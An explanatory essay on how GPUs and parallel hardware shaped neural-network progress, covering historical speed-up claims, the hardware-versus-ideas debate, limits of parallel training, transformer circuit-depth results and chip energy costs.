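Matrix products suit a GPU very well. Each entry in the result is a sum that doesn't depend on the others, so the GPU can run thousands of calculations side by side with the same instructions. Each number is also used many times. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations on only 2 million numbers, so a well-written program can fetch a block of numbers from memory and reuse it. This reuse matters because the GTX 280 can perform up to 933 billion operations a second but fetch only about 35 billion numbers in that time. Processing a batch of 192 examples lets the layer use each weight 192 times. With one example at a time, it would use each weight for a single multiplication and addition, and most of the arithmetic units would be idle until the next weight arrived.

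Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card is slower still. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds. At the speed that Lee and colleagues measured, the arithmetic would take five or six of those milliseconds. The paper's own figure for the arithmetic, only 0.5% of the total, can't be right, because the card would have to run at more than twenty times its peak speed. On either figure, most of the time would go on moving data, so a GPU is much more useful if the weights stay on the card throughout training.

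### From text detection to ImageNet

The first people to run neural networks on graphics cards had to express the calculations as drawing operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored the weights and inputs as two textures, the images that games use for surfaces such as brick or grass. They then had the card draw a rectangle covering the screen. The colour it computed for the pixel in row i and column j was the weighted sum for unit i and example j. Their network detected text in images, one patch of 11 × 11 pixels at a time. It was already trained, so the card only had to run it. Soon afterwards, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006), in *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, used a GPU to train a small network as well as run it.

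Networks for images often use convolutional layers, in which each unit takes its input from a small patch and the same weights apply to every patch, so the network can recognise a stroke or an edge anywhere in the image. The obvious way to program this uses many small loops, which run slowly. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) rearranged the calculation so that each layer became a matrix product in both the forward and the backward pass. This also made the network faster on a CPU, because very fast CPU libraries for multiplying matrices already existed.

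In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its graphics cards in a version of the C language instead of having to express their calculations as drawing operations. Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008), in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, used it to train support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks at the time. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Each training step adjusts the weights of two examples and then updates a number for every example in the dataset, so Catanzaro's team gave each example its own thread. On a $300 card, training on 561,012 examples took 34 minutes instead of more than 18 hours.

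Raina and colleagues wanted to train larger deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published examples they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they aimed for 100 million. They kept all the weights on the graphics card and loaded the images in large chunks, which cut the training time for a four-layer network of that size from several weeks to about a day. In the same year, *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported that a GPU sped up the training of convolutional networks about a hundredfold.

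In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained an old-fashioned neural network by ordinary backpropagation, with no convolution and no training on unlabelled data. The network was large for its time, with about 12 million weights. They slightly stretched and rotated the handwritten digits it trained on so that it kept seeing new ones. It got 35 of 10,000 test digits wrong, a record at the time. Training took about five days on a GTX 280 graphics processor, and would have taken more than six months on the CPU they compared it with.

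Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) changed most people's minds with *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, taken from a labelled collection called ImageNet. Training one network took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program could make five guesses at what each photograph showed. All five guesses were wrong for 15.3% of photographs with their entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, and for 26.2% with the best other entry. The researchers said that the size of the network was limited mainly by the memory on the cards and by how long they were willing to wait for training.

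GPUs made it possible to train large networks on far fewer machines. Google researchers had trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. A year later, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with four gaming GPUs each. With 16 machines, they could train a network with 11 billion weights.

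Coates and colleagues had to change the network's design to use the cards well. Their early code ran at only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion, because each unit was connected to its own small part of the image and the matrices were mostly zeros. They regrouped the units so that many shared the same part of the image, which turned the work into ordinary matrix products and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s.

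Here is how the speed-ups compare:

| Work | Task | GPU hardware | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung | Running a text detector | ATI Radeon 9700 Pro | CPU | About 20 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues | Training and running a two-layer network | A PC graphics card | 3 GHz Pentium 4 | Over 3 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Recognising characters | A card programmed through its drawing functions | Ordinary convolution code | 3.1–4.1 |
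| Catanzaro and colleagues | Training support vector machines | GeForce 8800 GTX | LIBSVM, a standard program, on a 2.66 GHz Core 2 Duo | 9–35 |
| Catanzaro and colleagues | Running support vector machines | GeForce 8800 GTX | LIBSVM on the same CPU | 81–138 |
| Raina and colleagues | Training one layer of a deep belief network | GeForce GTX 280 | A tuned library on a 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU | 13–73 |
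| Cireşan and colleagues | Training a digit network | GeForce GTX 280 | 2.66 GHz Core 2 Quad | 40 |
| Coates and colleagues | Training a network with a billion weights | 12 GTX 680 cards in 3 machines | 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines | Days in both cases |

### A hundred times faster than what?

Lee and colleagues, who all worked for Intel, thought that 100-fold speed-ups owed more to bad CPU code than to good GPUs. They tuned 14 common calculations for both the GTX 280 GPU and the Core i7 CPU, and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average. It was about 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, but slower than the CPU at sorting and at one kind of physics simulation. At matrix multiplication, the calculation that matters most for neural networks, it was 3.9 times as fast, with 364 billion FLOP/s against the CPU's 94 billion.

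A GPU that is four times as fast as a fully used CPU could appear about 60 times as fast if a well-written GPU program were compared with a simple CPU program. The simple program runs on one core and handles one number at a time, so on a chip with four cores that can each handle four numbers at once, it uses only a sixteenth of the available arithmetic capacity.

The earlier experiments support this too. When Catanzaro and colleagues rewrote the CPU program for running support vector machines, the GPU's speed advantage shrank from 81–138 times to 5–24 times. On handwritten digits it fell from 138 to 4.9 with no change to the GPU. Chellapilla and colleagues made their CPU code 2.4 to 3 times as fast by turning convolution into matrix products, so the GPU added only about a third more speed. The reported speed-up also depends on which steps are timed. Preparing textures took about 88% of the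 GPU time that Oh and Jung measured, and without it their speed-up of 20 would have been nearly 200.

Raina and colleagues' speed-ups are harder to dismiss, because they compared the GPU with a CPU running a fast, tuned library. But their largest figures are due in large part to the CPU slowing down on bigger layers. A layer with 36.9 million weights required about nine times as much work as one with 4.2 million. The GPU took 7.5 times as long and the CPU took 31 times as long, so the speed-up rose from 16 to 68. They attribute the larger speed-ups to the GPU working more efficiently on big matrices, but that explains only a small part of the increase.

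Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues at Berkeley replied in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*. They agreed that a speed-up of 100 doesn't mean that a GPU is a hundred times better as a chip. In their view, it measures what a programmer gained by rewriting an old program for a GPU, often with a different algorithm, and this gain is real for anyone who was using the old program. They also pointed out that Lee and colleagues had compared a GPU from June 2008 with a CPU from October 2009, which benefited from 16 more months of progress in chip manufacturing. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues favoured the GPU by leaving out the time for moving data to the card. Both groups had some stake in the answer, since Catanzaro later worked for Nvidia.

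I find it most useful to ask what the dispute means for AlexNet.

If the true speed gap was about fourfold, its five or six days of training would have taken about three weeks on two well-programmed CPUs, which is slow but bearable. If the gap was 40-fold, as Cireşan and colleagues measured, training would have taken more than seven months. Developers also need many trial runs before the one they publish, and even with the smaller gap, ten trials of three weeks each would take seven months.

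Lee and colleagues' results undercut the idea that GPU design made previously impossible work possible, because a good part of the gain came from careful programming, which CPU users could have done too. The results are still consistent with the claim that more computing was necessary, since a tuned CPU of 2009 was far faster than anything from the 1980s. GPUs also kept improving. Coates and colleagues measured 1,221 billion FLOP/s for matrix multiplication on an overclocked GTX 580, more than three times what Lee and colleagues got from the GTX 280.

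The comparison with Google's cluster partly reflects differences in price and wiring. If the cluster's 16,000 cores were at least half as fast as those of the Core i7, their combined peak speed was more than 15 times that of the 12 gaming cards. The cluster probably spent most of its time waiting for data to travel between machines. Google already had enough computing power for a network of that size, but GPUs and fast cables made one feasible for a university laboratory.

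### What had been missing?

A 1986 paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped create AlexNet, made backpropagation popular. By 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues were training convolutional networks to read digits. AlexNet was recognisably the same kind of program, which raises the question of why nobody built it then.

Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Running it on one image takes about 1.4 billion FLOP, training on that image takes about three times as much, and the full training run went through 1.2 million images about 90 times. In 1989, the same training would have taken about 1,500 years at 10 million FLOP/s, a generous figure for a workstation, or a year and a half at 10 billion FLOP/s, around the peak of the fastest supercomputers. Nobody would have given a supercomputer that long to a method most researchers doubted, and the labelled photographs didn't exist either.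 Computing and data were both limits, and more of only one would probably not have been enough to reach AlexNet's level of performance.

But AlexNet also contained newer ideas. Older networks mostly used a smooth S-shaped activation function, while AlexNet used one that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. In a test on small images, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with this function reached the same training error six times faster than one with an S-shaped function. That is a larger speedup than the factor of 3.9 between a GPU and a tuned CPU. They also used dropout, a new method that randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training so that the network can't rely on memorising its examples. Dropout improved the result by using more computation, since it roughly doubled the number of training steps.

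The activation function wasn't hard to think of, and Kunihiko Fukushima had used it in a 1969 model of vision. But people lacked evidence that it made large networks easier to train, and they could get it only by training large networks. This gives some support to the discovery claim, although a test on small images was enough to show the benefit.

The digit-recognition network built by Cireşan and colleagues is a cleaner test of how much hardware mattered, because its learning method was decades old. It set a record with little more than its large size, altered training images and a fast graphics card. However, the previous record was already about 40 errors in 10,000 images, so the improvement was small, and recognizing digits is much easier than recognizing objects in photographs.

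GPUs sped up support vector machines by about as much as they sped up neural networks, but neural networks still outperformed them. This is evidence that the choice of algorithm mattered as well as the hardware. Faster chips helped most with algorithms that kept improving as they got bigger and were trained on more examples.

Ilya Sutskever, another of AlexNet's creators, said in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the main ideas had been around for a long time, but that the field had lacked labelled data, computing power and the conviction that putting them together would work. Most researchers had thought that large neural networks couldn't be trained, and he worried about whether there would be enough computing power to train one that was big enough. If he is right, some of the delay came from people not trying, which neither faster chips nor new algorithms would have fixed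 directly.

### The strong hardware view

In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), the programmer Jeff Kaufman interviewed an anonymous friend at one of the main industry laboratories. The friend described progress in machine learning as "almost entirely constrained by hardware and data". The friend thought that with the hardware and data of 2017, researchers in the mid-1950s would have reached roughly the 2017 state of the art within ten to twenty years.

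In the friend's view, neglected areas of research catch up quickly once hardware improves, because the easy discoveries in them haven't been made yet. The friend's main example was backpropagation, which people understood decades before they had the computers to do much with it. Another was AlphaGo. Many people had thought champion-level Go was ten years away, and the friend said that was nearly true at the pace academic budgets allowed. But a company saw promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before.

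This is one person's opinion, and it can't be tested. It also leaves more room for ideas than it first appears to, because the work actually took about 60 years. The friend therefore attributed 40 or 50 of those years to limits in hardware and data, and the other 10 or 20 to people working out what to do. AlphaGo needed extra engineers as well as extra chips, and people spent years learning to write the GPU programs.

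Kaufman thought that the friend and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed mainly about how many of the best research directions people pursue. If people pursue most of them, a missing idea will turn up soon after the hardware that makes it useful, but if they pursue only a few, a good idea can go unused for years after machines are able to run it. The long neglect of neural networks fits either account, since machines were too slow for most of that time and few people were working on the networks.

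### Training in 2026

AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more GPUs "coming online next". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he could also have meant 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each, but that this would be far larger than any known training cluster. The plausible reading is 100,000 GPUs in about 1,400 racks. Huang also declared that AGI had arrived, but he did not define the term, and OpenAI's official account did not use it. Nvidia sells the chips and has invested $30 billion in OpenAI.

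Even if each of those GPUs were only as fast as an H100, the cluster would have a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed, the arithmetic for AlexNet's entire training would take about five milliseconds. The training itself could not finish that quickly, because the original run updated the weights about 840,000 times, and each update depended on the previous one.

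## How far can more processors stand in for faster ones?

A thousand slow processors can do as much arithmetic per second as one that is a thousand times faster. But they can replace it only if the work splits into pieces that don't depend on each other's results. AlexNet's training updates had to run one after another, and thinking may also involve steps that must happen in order.

In a few lines of *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy wrote that machines with many processors are much faster than a single processor can be, that parallelism has no other advantage, and that parallel machines are awkward to program. He was right that parallelism has no other advantage, in the sense that a serial machine with enough time and memory can compute anything a parallel machine can. A single processor can imitate a thousand others by carrying out one step for each of them in turn, and it will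 get the same results a thousand times more slowly. But a thousand slow processors can't always match the speed of one fast processor.

### The hundred-step argument

The brain gives a reason to expect more from parallelism. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, which made it thousands of times slower than a computer of the 1980s. Yet people can recognise a familiar face in a few hundred milliseconds. Feldman and Ballard (1982) compared these two figures in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*. At 5 milliseconds per step, for example, half a second leaves time for only 100 steps in a row, while programs that attempted similar tasks took millions. So the brain can't be running anything like those programs, and must do a huge amount of work at each step by using many neurons at once. Later experiments showed that people can classify a picture in about 100 milliseconds,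 which leaves time for only 20 such steps.

The number of neurons is also a constraint. The eye sends signals to the brain from about a million cells, so a method with a separate neuron for every pair of points on the retina would need about 10¹² neurons. As Feldman and others noted in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, this rules the method out, because the brain has only about 10¹¹.

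McCarthy could have accepted all this, because a fast enough serial computer would still get the same results. But it would have to update 10¹¹ neurons every 5 milliseconds, which leaves 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for each. Light travels only 15 micrometres in that time, and nobody knows how to build a serial computer that fast.

The argument covers only quick responses. Someone who spends an hour on a proof has time for 720,000 steps.

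### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine at MIT in the early 1980s as a computer with a more brain-like layout. The first model had up to 65,536 processors, each of which handled one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory. A controller broadcast every instruction to all of them, much as a group of units in a GPU shares an instruction. Hillis wanted to use the machine for artificial intelligence, by storing a network of facts with roughly one processor per concept so that it could search all the links at once for relevant facts.

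As McCarthy would have predicted, nobody had an algorithm that could give such a network common sense. Customers used the Connection Machine largely for scientific simulations, and Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Backpropagation, the learning algorithm behind present AI, did exist, and Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg ran it on a Connection Machine in 1987. But the machine, like every computer of the time, was too slow to do much with it.

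Daniel Hillis and Guy Steele showed in 1986 that several tasks that look serial can be done in parallel. Suppose 65,536 items form a chain, and each item records only which item comes next. A single processor can find the end by following the links one at a time, which takes about 65,536 steps. Hillis and Steele gave every item its own processor. In each round, every processor reads the link of the item it points to and copies it. Each link reaches two places ahead after one round and four after two rounds. After 16 rounds every processor has found the end, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536. This method takes about a million operations in total, but only 16 steps one after another.

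### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that even a small serial part puts a ceiling on the gain from extra processors. Suppose a job takes one hour on one processor, and people can divide a share p of that hour evenly among n processors. The rest takes as long as before, so the job now takes (1 − p) + p/n hours, and

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

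If 99% of the work is parallel, 1,000 processors finish it in 0.01 + 0.00099 = 0.01099 hours, which is 91 times as fast.

| Processors | Speed-up when 99% of the work is parallel |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 100 |

Going from 1,000 processors to 10,000 barely helps. Making each of the 1,000 processors twice as fast would raise the speed-up to 182, because this shortens the serial part as well. A better algorithm can help even more. If it cut the serial share from 1% to 0.1%, the original 1,000 processors would finish the job 500 times as fast as one.

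John Gustafson, at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people with a bigger machine usually give it a bigger job. They might run a simulation on a finer grid, for example, which mostly adds parallel work. Suppose the large machine spends a share s of its time on serial work and keeps all n processors busy for the rest. One processor would need s + (1 − s) × n times as long. With s = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the speed-up is 990. Gustafson and his colleagues reported speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021 for three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors.

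Both formulas are correct. Amdahl's 1% is a share of the time on one processor, while Gustafson's is a share of the time on the parallel machine. If a job takes the parallel machine 100 hours, one hour of serial work is 1% of it. One processor would need 99,001 hours for the same job, and the serial hour would be 0.001% of that.

Which formula is more useful depends on whether the job can grow. A robot catching a falling cup has a fixed job, so Amdahl's ceiling applies. Developers who train neural networks can make the networks bigger, which lets them use 100,000 chips at once, but a bigger network also needs more serial steps.

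### How developers split up a training run

With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the network and processes its share of a batch of examples. The groups then average the changes they calculated for each weight, and every copy makes the same update. A batch of 1,000 examples can be split among at most 1,000 copies.

With tensor parallelism, the chips divide up the weight matrices. If a layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, each of 100 chips can hold a block of 1,000 × 1,000 weights. Each chip receives only some of the inputs, so it can compute only part of each unit's sum. In every layer, the chips have to exchange these partial sums and add them up before the next layer can start.

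With pipeline parallelism, the chips divide up the layers, like stations on an assembly line. If the whole batch moves through eight stages together, seven of them are idle at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into m pieces and send them through one after another. With N stages, the idle share of the time is

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

With eight stages and 32 pieces, the processors are idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18%. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a newer schedule that removes this idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for. The schedule needs almost twice as many pieces as stages.

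Large training runs combine all these methods. Some also split the network into "experts", sub-networks that each handle only some of the text, and put the experts on different chips. But the chips still have to compute the layers in order and finish each update before starting the next. Using bigger batches reduces the number of updates needed, but only up to a point.

### The critical batch size

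The gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the error fastest. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient for all the data. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so the program can safely change the weights by more in one update. McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out roughly how much the error falls in one update with a batch of b examples:

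ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. The noise scale, b_noise, is S/|G|², where |G| is the length of the true gradient and S is the total variance of the gradients from single examples.

If the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, an update achieves about 9% of the greatest possible improvement. At the noise scale it achieves 50%, and at ten times the noise scale 91%. So the first tenfold increase multiplies the progress per update by 5.5 and the next by only 1.8. The critical batch size, beyond which bigger batches soon stop being worthwhile, is about equal to the noise scale. A run at that size needs about twice the minimum number of updates, so even unlimited chips for data parallelism could only halve that number.

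Developers can estimate the noise scale with almost no extra computation. In a data-parallel run, the program compares the length of each device's gradient with the length of the average gradient across devices, and the difference shows how much of the gradient was noise. The estimate depends on the step size, so it is only meaningful in a well-tuned run.

The noise scale grows as a network improves, because smaller errors take more examples to detect and correct. McCandlish and colleagues found that it depends on the network's error, not its size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), William Merrill and colleagues questioned whether the noise scale reliably predicts the critical batch size, which they measured directly by trying several batch sizes from the same point in a run. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off in networks with 1 billion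 and 7 billion weights. They trained the smaller network with 43% fewer updates by starting with small batches and enlarging them during training.

How far more processors can stand in for faster ones in the largest runs depends on how fast the critical batch size grows with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the sixth root of compute, which they derive from a scaling law. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth close to the cube root. A run with 1,000 times the compute typically uses about 32 times as much text. It needs ten times as many updates if the batch grows as the sixth root of compute, or about threefold, but only about three times as many if the batch grows as the cube root, or tenfold.

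### When more chips stop helping

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these assumptions to estimate how large a three-month training run can get. Their hard limit comes from latency, the delay before a chip can finish even a tiny calculation and pass on the result. They put it at about 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. In their simplified network, each of 100 blocks needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two steps of the same length in the backward pass. The limit then follows from a few lines of arithmetic:

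1. One update takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates.
3. With 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch, the network can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. The usual rule of 20 tokens per weight gives a network of 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights.
5. At six operations per weight per token, training takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

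No number of chips would allow a larger run under these assumptions. The maximum size of a run is very sensitive to them, because it grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of the latency and the number of layers. Doubling the length of the run to six months would quadruple it.

Chips become inefficient long before this. As developers spread a network over more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix and does less arithmetic for each number it fetches or exchanges, so it eventually spends much of its time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated Nvidia H100s in groups of eight, with fast links inside each group and a slower network between groups. They measured utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that the program achieves, and looked for the size of training run at which it fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

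| Assumption | Training compute at which utilisation falls |
|---|---|
| H100s with existing networks | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Shorter delays and fast links everywhere | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Existing hardware, with batches growing as DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The change in the last row raises the threshold by a factor of more than 100,000 without any new hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that change rather optimistic, but they think the biggest gains would have to come from algorithms that allow larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers. So even the limit on adding hardware depends largely on facts about algorithms that nobody has measured well.

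For now, extra chips work well. A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the low estimate for the one that trained GPT-6 Astra, would do about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at full speed, a twenty-fifth of the lowest threshold in the table. Developers may run out of money before they reach the limits of parallelism, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. However, those limits may be lower than estimated because the simulation assumes that chips never break down. The estimate also covers only training on existing text. When developers train a language model by trial and error, the model has to write out a long attempt before a program can score it, which adds serial steps.

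### Problems that seem to need many steps

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses sudoku to show that some work is easier to share than other work. Several people could work on an easy puzzle at once because many squares can be filled in independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra people would mostly have to wait. Solving many easy puzzles might take as many operations as solving one hard puzzle, but more processors would speed up only the easy ones.

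Computer scientists study this by asking what circuits can compute. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. This is the circuit's serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Two classes of problem matter most for transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models:

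- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n.
- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth at every input length. The number of gates can grow as a fixed power of n, and a gate can check whether most of its inputs are 1.

Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰. Working out where five cups end up after a long list of shuffles seems harder. Processors can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pair up the results, and so on. This handles 1,000 shuffles in 10 rounds, but longer lists need more rounds. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, most experts think this problem is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

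For some problems, nobody has found a shortcut like pairing. One is working out a circuit's output from its diagram and inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that every problem in P can be converted efficiently into this one, so a very fast parallel method for it would give a very fast parallel method for everything in P. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but nobody has ruled it out, and the chain of 65,536 items also looks serial until someone thinks of copying the links.

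### What one pass through a transformer can compute

In each layer of a transformer, every token collects information from other tokens through attention, then goes through a small network separately. All the tokens can do this at the same time, which is why transformers make such good use of GPUs.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit of fixed depth can then carry out each operation in a layer, including adding up information from all the tokens. Since the number of layers is also fixed, the depth of the whole circuit doesn't grow with the input. David Chiang extended the result to much higher precision in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024). If the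 number of bits is fixed, transformers are limited to a smaller class of problems, which excludes checking whether most of a string of bits are 1, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as almost everyone believes, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly in one pass. But this limit applies only when inputs can be arbitrarily long. Twenty rounds of pairing are enough for a million cup shuffles, so a network with 100 layers might handle any list a person would ever give it. No such shortcut is known for evaluating circuits, so 100 layers might not get much further than circuits about 100 gates deep.

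Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any type of network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. They allowed that the limits might even help by steering training towards simpler solutions.

### Adding depth by writing things down

A language model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and reading it back in. The text works as a memory, and every token adds another pass through all the layers.

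*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, by writing out tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote. The transformer therefore needs only t tokens to imitate t steps.

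How much this helps depends on the length of the chain. With about log n written steps, a transformer gains little or nothing. With about n steps, it can follow the cup shuffles. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P. These constructions use an idealised transformer, with attention that gives exactly equal weight to the tokens it selects and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

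| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass solves only problems in TC⁰ | Proved, with limited precision |
| One pass can't solve all systems of linear equations | True if TC⁰ is smaller than P, which nobody has proved |
| One pass can't follow cup shuffles of every length | True if this problem is outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved |
| A chain of about n steps can follow the cup shuffles | Proved, for an idealised transformer |
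| Chains that grow as a power of n solve exactly the problems in P | Proved, for an idealised transformer |
| Any equally parallel network has similar limits | Speculation |

In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a narrower limit that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. They showed that as inputs get longer, a language model with L layers can't keep applying L functions in sequence in one pass unless its layers also get wider.

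At 9 microseconds per multiplication, one forward pass through 100 blocks takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, which limits a single chain of thought to about 550 tokens per second. Adding chips lets a cluster run more chains at once, but it doesn't raise the limit for each chain. Developers can partly avoid this limit by having a small, fast model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, but the speedup depends on how many of the predictions are correct.

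### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, planning and predicting physical systems, will require more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They want developers to reconsider networks that reuse their layers, and chip designers to work on making processors faster as well as adding more of them.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that present networks are "provably incapable" of solving, in a single pass, the general case of problems such as predicting where colliding balls end up. Physicists have shown that idealised billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can carry out any computation, so a program that could always skip ahead to the balls' final positions could also skip ahead in any other computation. "Provably" is too strong, because the conclusion depends on the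 unproved assumption that some problems in P have no very fast parallel method.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A new proof shows that these steps don't add serial depth in the way that a chain of thought does, because extra steps only bring the output closer to a final result, and a fixed number already gets close enough. The proof applies only if the network is well trained and the output doesn't become more complex as the problem grows. In one study, image quality stopped improving after about 300 steps.

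In practical tests, deeper computation has done better than wider computation. On four sets of math problems, models did better when they wrote one long chain of reasoning than when they spent the same number of tokens on several short chains and took a majority vote. In a simulated walking task, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units.

These results support the hypothesis, but they don't show that the tasks are inherently serial. Majority voting is a weak way to use parallel computing because separate attempts can't build on each other's partial results. Models that shared those results might do better. School mathematics problems also usually take fewer than ten steps, well within the depth of a large network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in the worst case but not in most of the cases people meet, and that a parallel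 method may give an approximate answer that is good enough.

The comparison with the brain also suggests that serial speed is unlikely to be what keeps today's machines from matching human intelligence. A neuron takes about 5 milliseconds per step, and in that time a cluster can finish more than 500 matrix multiplications in a row, even with the delays between chips. The two kinds of step aren't equivalent, and an inefficient algorithm could cancel the advantage. But if someone finds an algorithm that needs a similar number of steps, computers are fast enough to complete any chain of thought that people can. The number of steps that must run in sequence is more likely to limit how much faster than people such a system could think.

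## Do specialised chips lift the limit, or decide which algorithms get tried?

When a general-purpose processor multiplies two numbers, it uses most of the energy to handle the instruction and move the numbers, and very little to multiply them. A chip designed for one kind of work can avoid much of this waste, which is why nearly all large neural networks now run on accelerators. But designers have to choose the kind of work years before the chip is available, and the chip may not work well for researchers with other ideas.

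### Where the energy goes

Engineers count the energy of a single step in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. The figures vary with the manufacturing process, but these are typical:

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Adding two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Reading a register, a tiny store beside the arithmetic units | 6 |
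| Reading the nearest cache | 10 |
| Control work for one instruction | 20–40 |
| Reading the largest cache | 100 |
| Reading a separate memory chip | 1,300–2,600 |

A CPU uses between 27 and 47 picojoules to carry out one instruction that reads a register and does a 16-bit multiplication, and the multiplication accounts for only 2% to 4% of that energy. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes more energy than a thousand such multiplications.

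The area of a CPU is divided in a similar way. In one Intel core, arithmetic takes up 21% of the space, caches 33% and control circuits 30%. Multiplying matrices involves almost no choices between instructions, so it barely needs the control circuits that predict those choices and reorder instructions. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an accelerator designed around matrix multiplication. In its second version, from 2017, arithmetic takes up 39% of the chip and control only 2%.

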